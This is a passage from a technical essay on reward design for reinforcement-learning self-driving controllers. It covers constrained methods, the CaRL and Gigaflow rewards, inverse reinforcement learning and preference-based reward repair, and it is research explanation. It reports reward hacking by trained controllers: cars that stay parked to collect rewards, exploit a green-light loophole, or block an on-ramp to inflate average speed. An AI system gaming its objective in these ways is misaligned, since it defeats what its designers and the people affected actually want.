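The multiplier therefore rises fastest when the car drives worst. This is the opposite of annealing, where the designer keeps the penalty low until the car has improved. Early in training, the controller may respond to the rising penalty by learning to stay parked, which satisfies any cap on collisions.

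The cap of 0.02 and the rate of 0.17 come from *CRLLK* (2025), in which Gao, Singh and colleagues trained small robot cars on the Duckietown platform to keep to their lane. (The paper prints the update with the sign reversed, presumably by mistake.) The reward was the distance travelled, with a cap on collisions and a cap of 5 centimetres on the average distance from the lane centre. They compared the method with PPO on a fixed reward, in one version with a few set actions and in another with continuous control.

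| Version | Distance reward | Distance from lane centre (cap 5 cm) | Collisions per episode (cap 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set actions, fixed reward | 46.6 | 9.9 cm | 0.38 |
| Set actions, caps | 69.0 | 6.6 cm | 0.17 |
| Continuous control, fixed reward | 51.3 | 10.4 cm | 0.34 |
| Continuous control, caps | 62.4 | 3.1 cm | 0.05 |

The capped cars drove further and collided less, but both versions exceeded the collision cap, one by a factor of 8.5 and the other by a factor of 2.5.

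Other researchers have had similar trouble. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested three standard constrained methods on a simulated racing course with a cost cap of 25. All three stayed within the cap on the easiest level but exceeded it on both harder levels, with a cost of 133 in the worst case. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), Yan, Cui and colleagues warn that violations are especially likely early in training and when conditions change.

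A car can also meet a cap and still be dangerous. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single multiplier limits the cost of whole drives, not the cost in each situation. If one drive in 50 passes through a difficult junction, a car that crashes there every time and nowhere else meets a cap of 0.02 crashes per drive.

The algorithm's other settings can weaken a limit too. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that compares a group of attempts at the same task and divides the differences in their total reward by the spread of that total. Suppose one drive in 100 breaks a limit, so the cost has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the progress reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal multipliers, the limit has only a fifth as much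 influence on learning as progress. Girgis and colleagues rescale each term separately before combining them, and report that their learner kept to its limits better, including on a driving benchmark.

The designer still has to choose the caps and define the costs. Like a single collision penalty, a single cap on collisions treats minor and serious ones alike. But a cap is much easier to justify than a weight. A designer can compare a cap of one crash per 2,000 km with accident records, and the figure keeps its meaning when someone rescales the progress reward. Girgis and colleagues state their caps as the share of drives that may break a rule, and a regulator could state limits the same way.

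With a cap on collisions, the algorithm still uses a weight, called the multiplier, which it works out from the cap. If the reward is 1 per metre and the multiplier settles at 300, the car will give up as much as 300 metres of progress to avoid one collision. A designer who finds that too little can tighten the cap. Once collisions are well below the cap, the multiplier shrinks towards zero, so further safety gets almost no weight, even if it would add only a second per trip.

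### Rewards that switch with the situation

Reward machines, which Abouelazm and colleagues suggested for driving in their 2024 review, give each stage of a drive its own reward. Because the current stage records what has happened so far, the reward can depend on the past. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a car that must stop at junctions when on an ordinary road but not when on a priority road, and receives its reward at the end only if it obeyed throughout. Yan and colleagues have since built a reward machine for highway driving in CARLA. They report better safety and efficiency than earlier methods, but their system also combines up to 11 networks and a rule for safe following distances, so the gains may not come from the reward machine. The designer has to choose the stages, the events that end each one and the rewards.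 The stages are easy to explain, but the rewards need as much justification as any other weight, and there are more of them. Abouelazm and colleagues also warn of over-engineering.

### The case for weights

The complaint that enough progress can outweigh a collision is largely about the size of the weights. In the earlier comparison, the original CARLA reward gives 1,003 for a completed trip of 1 km. With a crash penalty of 2,000, no reward the car could collect on that trip would make up for a crash. The car could still accept a small chance of a crash to save time. A one-in-a-million risk would lower the expected reward by 0.002, the same as losing 2 millimetres of progress.

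A strict order forbids this trade, although drivers make it whenever they pull out into a gap or set off at all. If staying parked is even slightly safer than driving, a car that puts safety strictly first never leaves. Such an order violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory. If the outcomes are arriving on time, arriving a minute late and dying in a crash, the car would not accept any chance of dying, however small, to save the minute. At USDOT's prices, saving the minute justifies a risk of up to 1 in 38 million.

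Ranked objectives have a practical advantage in training. A network that estimates only the risk of collision predicts numbers of ordinary size, whatever dollar value society puts on a death, so it doesn't have to learn cents and millions of dollars together. A designer who uses separate networks can still combine their estimates with weights when the car chooses an action.

The ranking itself becomes usable with a threshold for acceptable risk. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each rule by

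$$r_{\text{risk}} = \max(\rho - \gamma_r,\ 0)$$

where $\rho$ is the estimated risk of breaking the rule and $\gamma_r$ is the threshold. Paths below the threshold count as equally safe, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. Wongpiromsarn's example of a hard choice is a motorway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit and keeping up with the traffic may both raise the risk of an accident.

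But with a threshold, risk counts for nothing below a certain level and is forbidden above it. Suppose the threshold for the risk of death is 1 in 38 million per manoeuvre. The car would then accept a risk of 1 in 40 million to save one second, although at the official prices the risk costs 34 cents and the second is worth 0.6 cents. It would refuse a risk of 1 in 30 million, which costs 46 cents, even to save an hour worth $21.80.

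## Does a simpler reward work when training is larger?

A designer who can't justify the weights in a reward function can try using fewer. Early researchers got cars to keep their lane on empty roads by rewarding forward speed and ending the episode at any infraction. In traffic, learners seemed to need more guidance, so designers added terms for target speed, lane position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues argue in *CaRL* that these extra terms help when training is weak but limit what stronger training can achieve. They returned to a simple reward and trained on far more driving.

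### A reward for progress alone

The *CaRL* reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step. Each $p_t$ is a soft penalty factor, which equals 1 while the car obeys a rule and falls towards 0 when it doesn't. $T$ is a terminal penalty, subtracted when certain infractions end the episode. These are the settings for CARLA:

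| Behaviour | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Collision, or running a red light | episode ends; subtract 1 |
| Leaving the road, ignoring a stop sign, straying over 30 m from the route, or not moving for 90 s | episode ends; nothing subtracted |
| Driving on the sidewalk or in the opposite lane | factor 0 |
| Distance from the lane centre, outside junctions | factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
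| Speeding | factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| On course to hit something within 1 s | factor 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Breaking any of six comfort limits | factor falls by 1/12 per limit broken, for the next 500 steps |

Multiplying the reward terms avoids some faults of weighted sums. A car parked in the middle of its lane gets no reward, because its lane factor of 1 is multiplied by zero progress. Speeding also lowers the reward. Where the limit is 50 km/h, an extra 1 km/h adds 2% to the progress but takes 12.5% off the reward.

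The factors also allow exceptions. A car gets no reward while it is in the opposite lane passing a parked van, but it also gets none while waiting behind the van. If the way is clear, overtaking therefore has the higher return at any discount factor. By contrast, with the per-step penalty in the earlier van example, a car with a discount factor of 0.9 waited forever.

A factor has no effect on a stopped car, so a driver who brakes violently to a stop would escape a brief comfort penalty. This may be why the comfort and near-collision factors last for 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

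The Roach reward instead adds up terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and heading, which a rule-based planner calculates. Roach's designers noted that this planner sometimes gives a higher reward to a worse situation. It also sets a top speed of 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h, while other traffic in the benchmark drives at up to 80 km/h. However well the car learns, the reward gives it no reason to drive better than the planner. The Roach reward also has no limit on what a car can collect by waiting, which led to the loophole at green lights, whereas a *CaRL* route is worth 100 points in total.

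### Larger mini-batches

PPO divides each batch of driving into mini-batches and adjusts the network once for each. A larger mini-batch averages over more driving, so each adjustment is less noisy. It also lets many simulators supply data at once, which makes long training runs practical.

Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on both rewards with mini-batches of 256 and 1,024 time steps. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the CARLA driving score across five runs.

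| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| *CaRL* | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small mini-batches, the simple reward did worse, as earlier researchers had found. With larger ones, it improved by 17 points, while the Roach reward became almost useless. On many routes, cars trained with the Roach reward didn't drive at all, because a stationary car still collects the rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that the noise in small mini-batches helps a learner escape this local optimum, but they didn't test this separately.

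Another possible cause is that the Roach cars had too few updates. With 10 million samples (time steps of driving), quadrupling the mini-batch size cuts the number of updates from about 156,000 to 39,000. By the end of training, the Roach cars had started to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so they may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck. Performance with the simple reward improved despite the same reduction in updates, so that reward works better in this setting. But the experiment doesn't show that the Roach reward would fail in a longer run.

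The comparison also doesn't show that the simple reward is better when each reward is used with its best setting. The scores are then 38 and 34, and with five runs each, the difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points. At 10 million samples, the simple reward's clearest advantage is that it tolerates large mini-batches.

### 300 million samples

Jaeger and colleagues then increased the training from 10 million to 300 million samples and the mini-batch from 1,024 to 16,384. The run took a week on a server with eight A100 chips. The driving score rose from 31 to 64, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 7 to 2. The larger run made less than twice as many updates as the smaller one, but each update used 16 times as many samples.

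The smaller run started from 31 rather than 38 because Jaeger and colleagues had meanwhile made the observation harder to use. They widened the car's view to show fast traffic in time, and they stopped drawing the planned route outside junctions. The drawn route had limited the cars' driving, as a hint in the reward can. Even when the reward left the choice of lane open, the cars had mostly followed the line, including its lane changes at fixed places, and had crashed on highways as a result.

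With 10 million samples, the new observation reduced vehicle collisions by about a third but lowered route completion from 94% to 63% because the cars often took wrong turns. With 300 million samples, route completion recovered to 82%. Jaeger and colleagues say the wider view was important for scores above 50.

The table compares the result with other controllers on the same 36 routes.

| Controller | Method | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle-collision rate |
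|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 |
| *CaRL* | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 |
| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 2.55 |

The 42-point lead over Roach is not a fair test of the two rewards, because Roach had a thirtieth of the training data, its original settings and a narrower view. Jaeger and colleagues report no run of the Roach reward with 300 million samples. The increase from 31 to 64 is better evidence. The reward stayed the same, so the increase shows that a controller trained with a simple reward can improve with much more training.

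The Think2Drive score is also uncertain. Its designers had not released their code, so Jaeger and colleagues had to guess several settings to rebuild it. The designers themselves reported a score of 56.8, but on different routes.

PDM-Lite scores highest partly because it has information that no car on a road could have. It receives the type and exact settings of each staged hazard in advance, such as a car about to run a red light, and has special rules for some hazards. It also drives more slowly than *CaRL*, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4, which may help it avoid collisions. The *CaRL* cars failed mostly by missing highway exits and by not getting out of the way in time when another car ran a red light.

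### How much does a crash cost?

A perfect drive earns 100 under both the driving score and the reward used by Jaeger and colleagues, so the two have the same best outcome, as they say. But the two can rank imperfect drives differently. Suppose one car stops for good halfway, while another hits a vehicle halfway and then finishes the route. Under the older scoring rule, with a typical factor of 0.65 for the collision, the first scores 50 and the second 65. Under the reward, the first earns 50 and the second 49, because the collision ends its episode.

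The reward also fails the earlier comparison with a parked car. To make driving worthwhile only above $N$ safe trips per crash, the designer would need a terminal penalty of

$$T = 100N + 50$$

On routes of 1 km, the length used in training, the drunk teenager's 2,000 km between crashes would require a penalty of about 200,000.

Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty $T$ small so that a beginner isn't penalised for starting to drive. On a 1 km route, every 10 metres earns one point. Without discounting, a car therefore gains by setting off if it averages more than $10T$ metres before it crashes. That distance is 10 metres for a penalty of 1, which even a poor driver can manage, and 2,000 km for a penalty of 200,000.

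Most of the deterrent against crashing comes from ending the episode. At 16.4 km/h, the car earns about 0.046 points per step, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the rest of a long route is worth about 4.6 points. A crash forfeits those points and subtracts 1, so the car loses about 5.6 points, the equivalent of 12 seconds of driving. The deterrent weakens towards the end of the route. With 10 metres to go, the car can earn only one more point, so it loses about 2 points if it crashes.

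This is still a low price. Suppose the car can wait one second for a gap or pull out at once and risk a crash. Waiting costs about 0.44 points because it delays all later rewards, so pulling out has the higher return if the risk is below

$$\frac{0.44}{5.6} \approx 8\%$$

At the official American values of time and life, saving one second of a passenger's time justifies a risk of death of about 1 in 2.3 billion. The fact that most crashes are not fatal can't account for a difference this large.

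The near-collision factor encourages some caution. It halves the reward for 50 seconds, so a car travelling at the same speed loses about 2.3 points, two-fifths of what it would lose in a crash. A car that pulls out into a tight gap may therefore lose points even if it doesn't crash. But the designers chose the size of this factor, its duration and the one-second forecast behind it.

### What the designer still has to set

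The *CaRL* reward has only one source of points, but it also has six infractions that end an episode and five soft penalties. Jaeger and colleagues still had to choose the size of each penalty, the discount factor and the comfort limits. They admit that the comfort limits for CARLA are loose and not based on data from people. The braking limit is 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can reach in an emergency stop.

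The lane-centre factor is close to the kind of hint the reward was meant to avoid. Without it, the cars still learned to drive, but they used any part of the road regardless of lanes. The factor corrects the reward's description of good driving, since other road users expect cars to keep to their lanes. But it also reduces a car's reward when the car moves over within its lane to give a cyclist more room.

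When Jaeger and colleagues moved from CARLA to nuPlan, they had to change the reward again. A nuPlan scene always lasts 15 seconds, even if the car reaches the end of its route earlier, and after that the car had no reward left to lose. They found that cars drove aggressively to make quick progress and cared less about collisions. They added a bonus for every step survived:

$$r^*_t = 0.4\,r_t + \frac{60}{150}$$

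A scene has 150 steps. Surviving all of them earns 60 points and completing the route earns 40, so most of this "progress" reward is for surviving. The survival points happen to correct the ranking of a crash and a parked car, because standing still for the whole scene earns 60, while driving well and crashing halfway earns about 50. But the tolerance for risk is still high, because a controller that completes one trip for every four such crashes earns about the same on average as the parked car.

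The bonus is an ordinary case of trial-and-error reward design. A simpler reward left the designers with fewer such decisions, but not with none.

### A weighted sum wins on nuPlan

The nuPlan results are averages over 1,118 scenes, with replayed traffic in one set of tests and reactive traffic in the other.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
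| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| *CaRL*, progress reward | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| *CaRL*, weighted sum | 93.9 | 93.1 |

The planner trained with the progress reward beat the other purely learned planners in the comparison but not the rule-based ones. To beat those too, Jaeger and colleagues went back to summing separate rewards for progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2 as in nuPlan's score. They also doubled the training to 1 billion samples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

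The paper doesn't recommend this reward in general because cars trained with it drove worse in CARLA. A stationary car can earn the full amount for time to collision, speed and comfort, which together make up 11 of the reward's 16 parts. In CARLA the car starts from rest and can stay there. In nuPlan it starts each scene at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so it can't just stay parked, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops.

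The same reward can therefore work well in one simulator and poorly in another. Here the designers didn't have to tune the four weights, because the benchmark's organisers had already chosen them. A designer with no benchmark score to copy would still have to tune the weights.

### Random weights and self-play

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) kept the weighted sum but avoided choosing a single set of weights. They built Gigaflow, a self-play system whose reward the Tartu team later used as a model for its own. Gigaflow's reward has terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying in the centre of the lane and pointing along it. It penalises running red lights and stop signs, and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk.

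As in the Tartu simulator, each driver gets its own random weights $c_j$, so its reward is

$$r = \sum_j c_j\,r_j$$

The policy receives these weights as an input, an approach called reward conditioning. The designer can then make the trained driver cautious or aggressive by changing the weights, without retraining it.

Some drivers are careful, some are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No driver can see another's weights or destination, so each has to learn to cope with other drivers without knowing in advance how they will behave.

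With reward conditioning, trial and error takes much less training. The designer trains once and tests the 243 combinations of weights from the earlier tuning example on the finished policy, instead of training 243 times. This may also help with the beginner that stays parked, because drivers with low collision weights can still earn more reward by moving, and the careful drivers use the same network, which learns from that experience.

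But someone still has to choose the terms, the ranges of the weights and the final setting. In the Tartu version, even the highest penalty for a crash at 50 km/h equals only the reward for about ten waypoints, so no available setting comes close to penalizing one realistically.

Gigaflow trained in 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on eight maps totalling 136 km of road. A full run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one eight-chip server. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, a full run cost less than $8,000.

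Much of this driving was uneventful, such as following a straight road between junctions. The algorithm therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, keeping those in which an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected.

Some skills appeared only after extensive training. In one test, an obstacle forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million samples, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, they drove forward and avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes. They began to manage it after 5 billion, and all of them did so reliably after 100 billion. They learned this without a specific reward for merging, which a designer who had stopped at 1 billion samples might well have added.

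The finished policy beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator based on Waymo's recordings) without training on any of their recorded drives. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and blamed none on their policy. The Waymax result is less convincing because the route given to the policy there reveals which lane the human driver took, as Jaeger and colleagues point out.

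The figure of 3 million km between incidents comes from Gigaflow's own simulator. For that test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances, let the cars act more often and gave every driver weights that put safety first. They compare this with the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the Gigaflow cars drove among careful copies of themselves, without the reckless and distracted people found on real roads.

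### Does the sum of terms cause the trouble?

Gigaflow complicates the explanation in *CaRL*. Jaeger and colleagues saw training fail with large mini-batches of 1,024 samples, and they blame trade-offs between reward terms. For Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained an excellent driver with the same algorithm, a reward that summed many terms, and batches of 256,000.

A weighted sum can therefore work with very large batches. The Roach reward may have failed because its terms reward a stationary car for being in the right place, or because its training run was too short. Gigaflow's random weights may also have helped, since a driver can get stuck under one set of weights but not under another.

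Jaeger and colleagues have a stronger case on efficiency. Their tuned nuPlan planner scored 93.1 in reactive traffic after 1 billion samples, while Gigaflow scored 93.8 after 1 trillion. They suspect Gigaflow needed more data because it learns many driving styles at once. The thousandfold gap overstates the difference, because Gigaflow counts a sample for every road user in a scene and was trained on different maps. Gigaflow also simulates so much faster that the two runs needed similar amounts of computing.

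Large-scale training also moved some of the trial and error from the reward to the simulator. Once Gigaflow's cars hardly ever crashed, rare programming errors caused most of the remaining incidents. Some maps, for example, had gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes, and the simulator counted a car as off the road if one of its corners fell into a gap. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the incidents and fixed the errors. Without these fixes, the reward would have penalized good driving. Sisask and colleagues followed the same general approach in Tartu but did not match Gigaflow's results, so a similar reward and self-play are not enough on their own.

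### Self-play in 2026

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues at Applied Intuition, a self-driving software company, object in *TerraZero* (2026) that Gigaflow's streets lack much of what real drivers encounter. Their simulator takes its maps from Waymo, nuPlan and CARLA and adds parked cars, crashed vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. They also randomise the reward weights in each episode. The simulator penalises collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction, and it can stop or remove the agent responsible.

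*TerraZero* handles part of the comfort problem outside the reward. The policy controls the car's jerk directly, within fixed limits, so the car can't change its acceleration abruptly even if that would earn more reward. The designer still has to choose the limits, but doesn't have to weigh them against progress. A similar limit wouldn't work for collisions, because they depend on what other people do.

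The system also uses PopArt, the method for rescaling returns described earlier, which suits a learner whose reward weights keep changing. Wu and colleagues report that one policy took first place both on the standard nuPlan scenes and on InterPlan, a harder set with unusual situations such as construction zones. They believe it is the first fully learned policy to do so. It was trained without examples of human driving. Since the training differs from Gigaflow's in its maps, traffic, vehicle physics and algorithm, we can't tell from the result how much the reward contributed.

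A policy that drives well against copies of itself may still be unpredictable to humans, as *SPACeR* (2025) warns. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

All these policies receive exact positions from the simulator, whereas a real car must rely on sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that drives from camera images. Reinforcement learning with a large image network would have been too slow, so it was used only for a small "teacher" that receives exact positions. The teacher learned by self-play, and its reward was a weighted sum with random weights, as in Gigaflow.

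They then trained a "student" to copy the teacher. The student drove every car in a simulator that draws the world as simple boxes. For each situation the student got into, the teacher supplied the path it would have taken, and the student learned to match that path, so it also learned to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, they adapted the image-processing part of the network to real camera data and left the driving part unchanged.

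In HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images, the student averaged 38.5 on the driving score, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving and 38.1 for a version of that network trained with additional simulated data. The student did much better than the network trained on human driving on medium scenes (51.9 compared with 34.6), but worse on the most extreme scenes (21.6 compared with 32.5).

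The student is trained only to match the teacher's path and never receives a reward, but the teacher's reward still affects how the student drives. If the teacher had learned to swerve around the end of a red-light line, the student would learn to copy the swerve. A designer who looked only at the student's training would find no reward term that caused it.

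## Can the reward be learned from human driving and human judgement?

Drivers trade time against risk and comfort, and recordings of their driving show how. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour would be close to the best possible. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, calls it a major benefit that nobody has to write the reward by hand, since people balance speed against comfort, safety and social norms in complicated ways.

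In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Four years later, Pieter Abbeel and Ng applied a method for this to a driving simulator, where it learned different driving styles from different demonstrations, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). A reward can also be learned from people's judgements of finished drives, and the reward a designer has written can be used as evidence of what the designer wanted.

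### Weights that explain recorded driving

A common version of the method rests on the principle of maximum entropy, which Zhu and Zhao trace to work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues. It assumes that people usually choose good drives and sometimes choose worse ones:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here $\xi$ is a drive, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as the seconds lost and the number of close passes, and $w$ holds their weights. The return is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. $Z$ is the sum of the same exponential over all possible drives, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

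Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist and can either wait 10 seconds or squeeze past. If each second subtracts 0.1 and a close pass subtracts 2, waiting has a return of −1 and squeezing past has a return of −2. The formula predicts that drivers wait 73% of the time.

Now suppose recorded drivers wait 90% of the time. They average 0.1 close passes and 9 seconds of delay, while the model predicts 0.27 close passes and 7.3 seconds. The algorithm therefore raises the penalty for close passes and lowers the penalty for delay, and repeats this until the predicted averages match the recorded ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the general rule that each weight changes in proportion to the gap between the recorded and predicted averages of its feature.

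Nobody can list every possible drive, so practical systems compare the recorded drive with a limited set of alternatives. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which models human drivers for simulated traffic, uses generated drives with the same starting point as the recorded one. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses the candidate paths that the vehicle's planner already produces. The candidate closest to what the driver did counts as the driver's choice.

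### Why many rewards fit the same driving

More than one pair of penalties fits the cyclist example, because the model predicts 90% whenever the penalty for a close pass is 2.2 more than the penalty for 10 seconds of delay.

| Penalty per second | Penalty per close pass | One close pass equals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | no amount of delay |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 32 s |
| 1 | 12.2 | 12 s |

A designer wants to know the exchange rate in the last column but can't get it from these recordings. Recordings from a different situation would help. If drivers split evenly when waiting takes 30 seconds, only one pair of weights fits both cases, about 0.11 per second and 3.3 per close pass, so a close pass counts as much as a 30-second wait.

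Variety doesn't remove every ambiguity. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour. Potential-based hints are one source of ambiguity because they add the same amount to every drive from a given start. They therefore cancel out of the formula, and they can't be detected from any recording.

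The collision penalty is even harder to learn, because recordings of competent drivers contain almost no crashes. Suppose every recorded moment offers a safe path and an otherwise identical path that ends in a crash, and the drivers always take the safe one. A heavier crash penalty then always fits the recordings better, so the algorithm would keep raising it forever. To prevent this, researchers subtract a small term from the measure of fit that grows with the size of the weights. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* subtracts 0.001 times the sum of the squared weights.

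With that charge, the crash penalty in this example settles at about 4.7, and the fitted model still predicts that a driver will choose the crash about once in 107 such moments. With a charge a tenth as large, the penalty settles at about 6.6. The recordings show that the penalty should be large, but how large depends on the charge, which is a technical setting.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues informally that a learned reward will probably be close to the true one if the true reward is likely to be simple, the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards, and its assumptions about how people act on their goals are good enough for rewards of that kind. It is an open question whether a reward that covers safety, law, comfort and progress counts as simple.

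Even a reward fitted perfectly to human driving captures what drivers do, which may differ from what anyone wants from an automated car. On a motorway where most people drive at 80 mph despite a limit of 65, the fitted penalty for speeding would be close to zero. The fitted weights also reflect the driver's interests, even though some of the risk falls on cyclists.

### A learned reward on the Las Vegas Strip

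The best-known difficulty in computing these weights is how long it takes. Zhu and Zhao explain that the algorithm has to work out how a car would drive under each reward it tries, and many early methods solved a complete planning problem every time. Jaeger and colleagues needed 32 hours for a training run to reproduce Roach. If each adjustment to the weights required a run of that length, a few hundred adjustments would take more than a year on one chip.

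DriveIRL, the system in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), avoids most of this work. A generator proposes a set of paths, and the system picks the one with the highest learned reward. The reward is therefore used while the car is driving, and no policy has to be trained on it first.

After tests in simulation and on closed courses, the team tried the car on the Las Vegas Strip, in heavy traffic and among vehicles picking up hotel guests. Without its safety filter, the car stayed in autonomous mode for 8.8 of the route's 11 miles. The operator was required to take over in certain places, such as construction zones and bus stops, and also intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. The test shows that a car using a reward fitted to human driving can handle real traffic for a few miles, but 11 miles are far too few to measure a crash rate.

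The safety filter is a set of hand-written rules that removes bad paths before the planner uses the learned reward to choose one. *TreeIRL* (2025), which describes a later planner, reports that such a filter substantially improves DriveIRL's safety. DriveIRL's designers thus learned the everyday trade-offs from people but used rules outside the reward for some of the most serious matters.

Adversarial imitation is another way to avoid solving a planning problem for every reward. One network learns to tell human driving from the policy's driving, and the policy receives a higher reward when that network classifies its driving as human. However, the designer has no list of weights to inspect. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists safety, interpretability and generalisation as persistent problems for inverse reinforcement learning in cars that drive directly from sensor data.

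### Choosing between two drives

People can judge drives that they couldn't perform, and crashes that nobody should stage. In preference learning, a judge sees two drives, A and B, and says which is better. The usual model of the answer is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the returns. If they are equal, the judge picks either drive half the time. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. This is the maximum-entropy formula for a choice between two drives, with a judge in place of the driver. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the answers as well as possible.

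The choice of questions matters a great deal. Take the original CARLA reward, which gives 1,003 for a completed trip of 1 km, 501 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. If 90% of judges prefer the parked car to the crash, the fitted reward has to lower the crash to −2.2. The order is now right, but by the formula for the indifference point, the reward demands only

$$N = \frac{0 - (-2.2)}{1003 - 0} \approx 0.002$$

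safe trips per crash. A car that crashed on 997 trips out of 1,000 would still earn more by driving than by staying parked.

To get a realistic penalty, the designer would have to ask judges about risks. If judges would rather stay at home than use a car that crashes once in 1,000 trips, the crash penalty has to be about a million. A recording of a single drive can't show that crash rate, so the designer has to state it in the question.

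### Repairing a written reward

A designer who already has a reward can use preferences to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, present this as an automatic replacement for trial-and-error design, which they consider slow and dependent on expertise that many designers lack. Each round has four steps:

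1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect drives from this policy and from a reference policy, which need not be good.
3. Ask a judge to compare the drives in pairs.
4. Fit a correction, a network that adds to or subtracts from the written reward at each step.

Two rules keep the correction small. The first discourages changing the reward for drives that the written reward already ranks correctly. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the second favours lowering the reward for the worse drive over raising it for the better one. Both rules suit loopholes, where the written reward scores bad driving too highly. Their influence shrinks over the rounds, in case the written reward has some other fault.

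In one of their four test tasks, a program controls a group of automated cars on a simulated highway. It should keep all the traffic flowing, but the written reward increases with average speed. The cars learn to block an on-ramp so that nobody can merge, which can raise the average. If 20 cars travel at 25 m/s while five stand on the ramp, the average is 20 m/s. If the five merge and everyone slows to 18 m/s, the average is 18 m/s.

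The repaired reward led to better traffic than the reference policy, which imitated a few demonstrations of human driving. Traffic was the only one of the four tasks in which the method never outperformed all the other methods by a statistically significant margin. After two corrections, it did about as well as standard preference learning, which learns the reward from scratch. Each method had three training runs, so small differences would be hard to detect.

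Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the answers about these drives from the true reward with the logistic formula instead of asking people, because enough expert judgements would have cost too much. The simulated answers therefore contained the kind of errors that the method assumes, although the researchers also tried noisier answers. *DriveReward* (2026) avoids the cost by taking its scores from a vision-language model, and *SPACeR* cites work that derives preferences from recorded driving.

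Learned rewards can also have loopholes. In the traffic task, further training on the repaired reward did no harm. But in another task, giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, performance eventually got worse when training continued beyond the amount used during the repair.

A safety driver who takes the wheel is also judging the car's driving. In 2018 Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained a car with a reward for the distance it drove without an intervention. This reward needs no weights for lane position, speed or comfort, because the safety driver decides what is unacceptable. But an intervention ends the run whether it prevents a scraped kerb or a serious crash, and the car learns different behaviour from a nervous driver than from a relaxed one. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* describes more recent work that uses takeovers to refine a car's safety constraints.

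### The written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with certain roads in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine treat this reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in situations like those in which the designer tested it.

Suppose a designer tests a car in a town without cyclists and leaves the weight for passing close to a cyclist at 0. A weight of −50 would have produced exactly the same driving there, so the 0 carries no information. The method expresses this as

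$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\,\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

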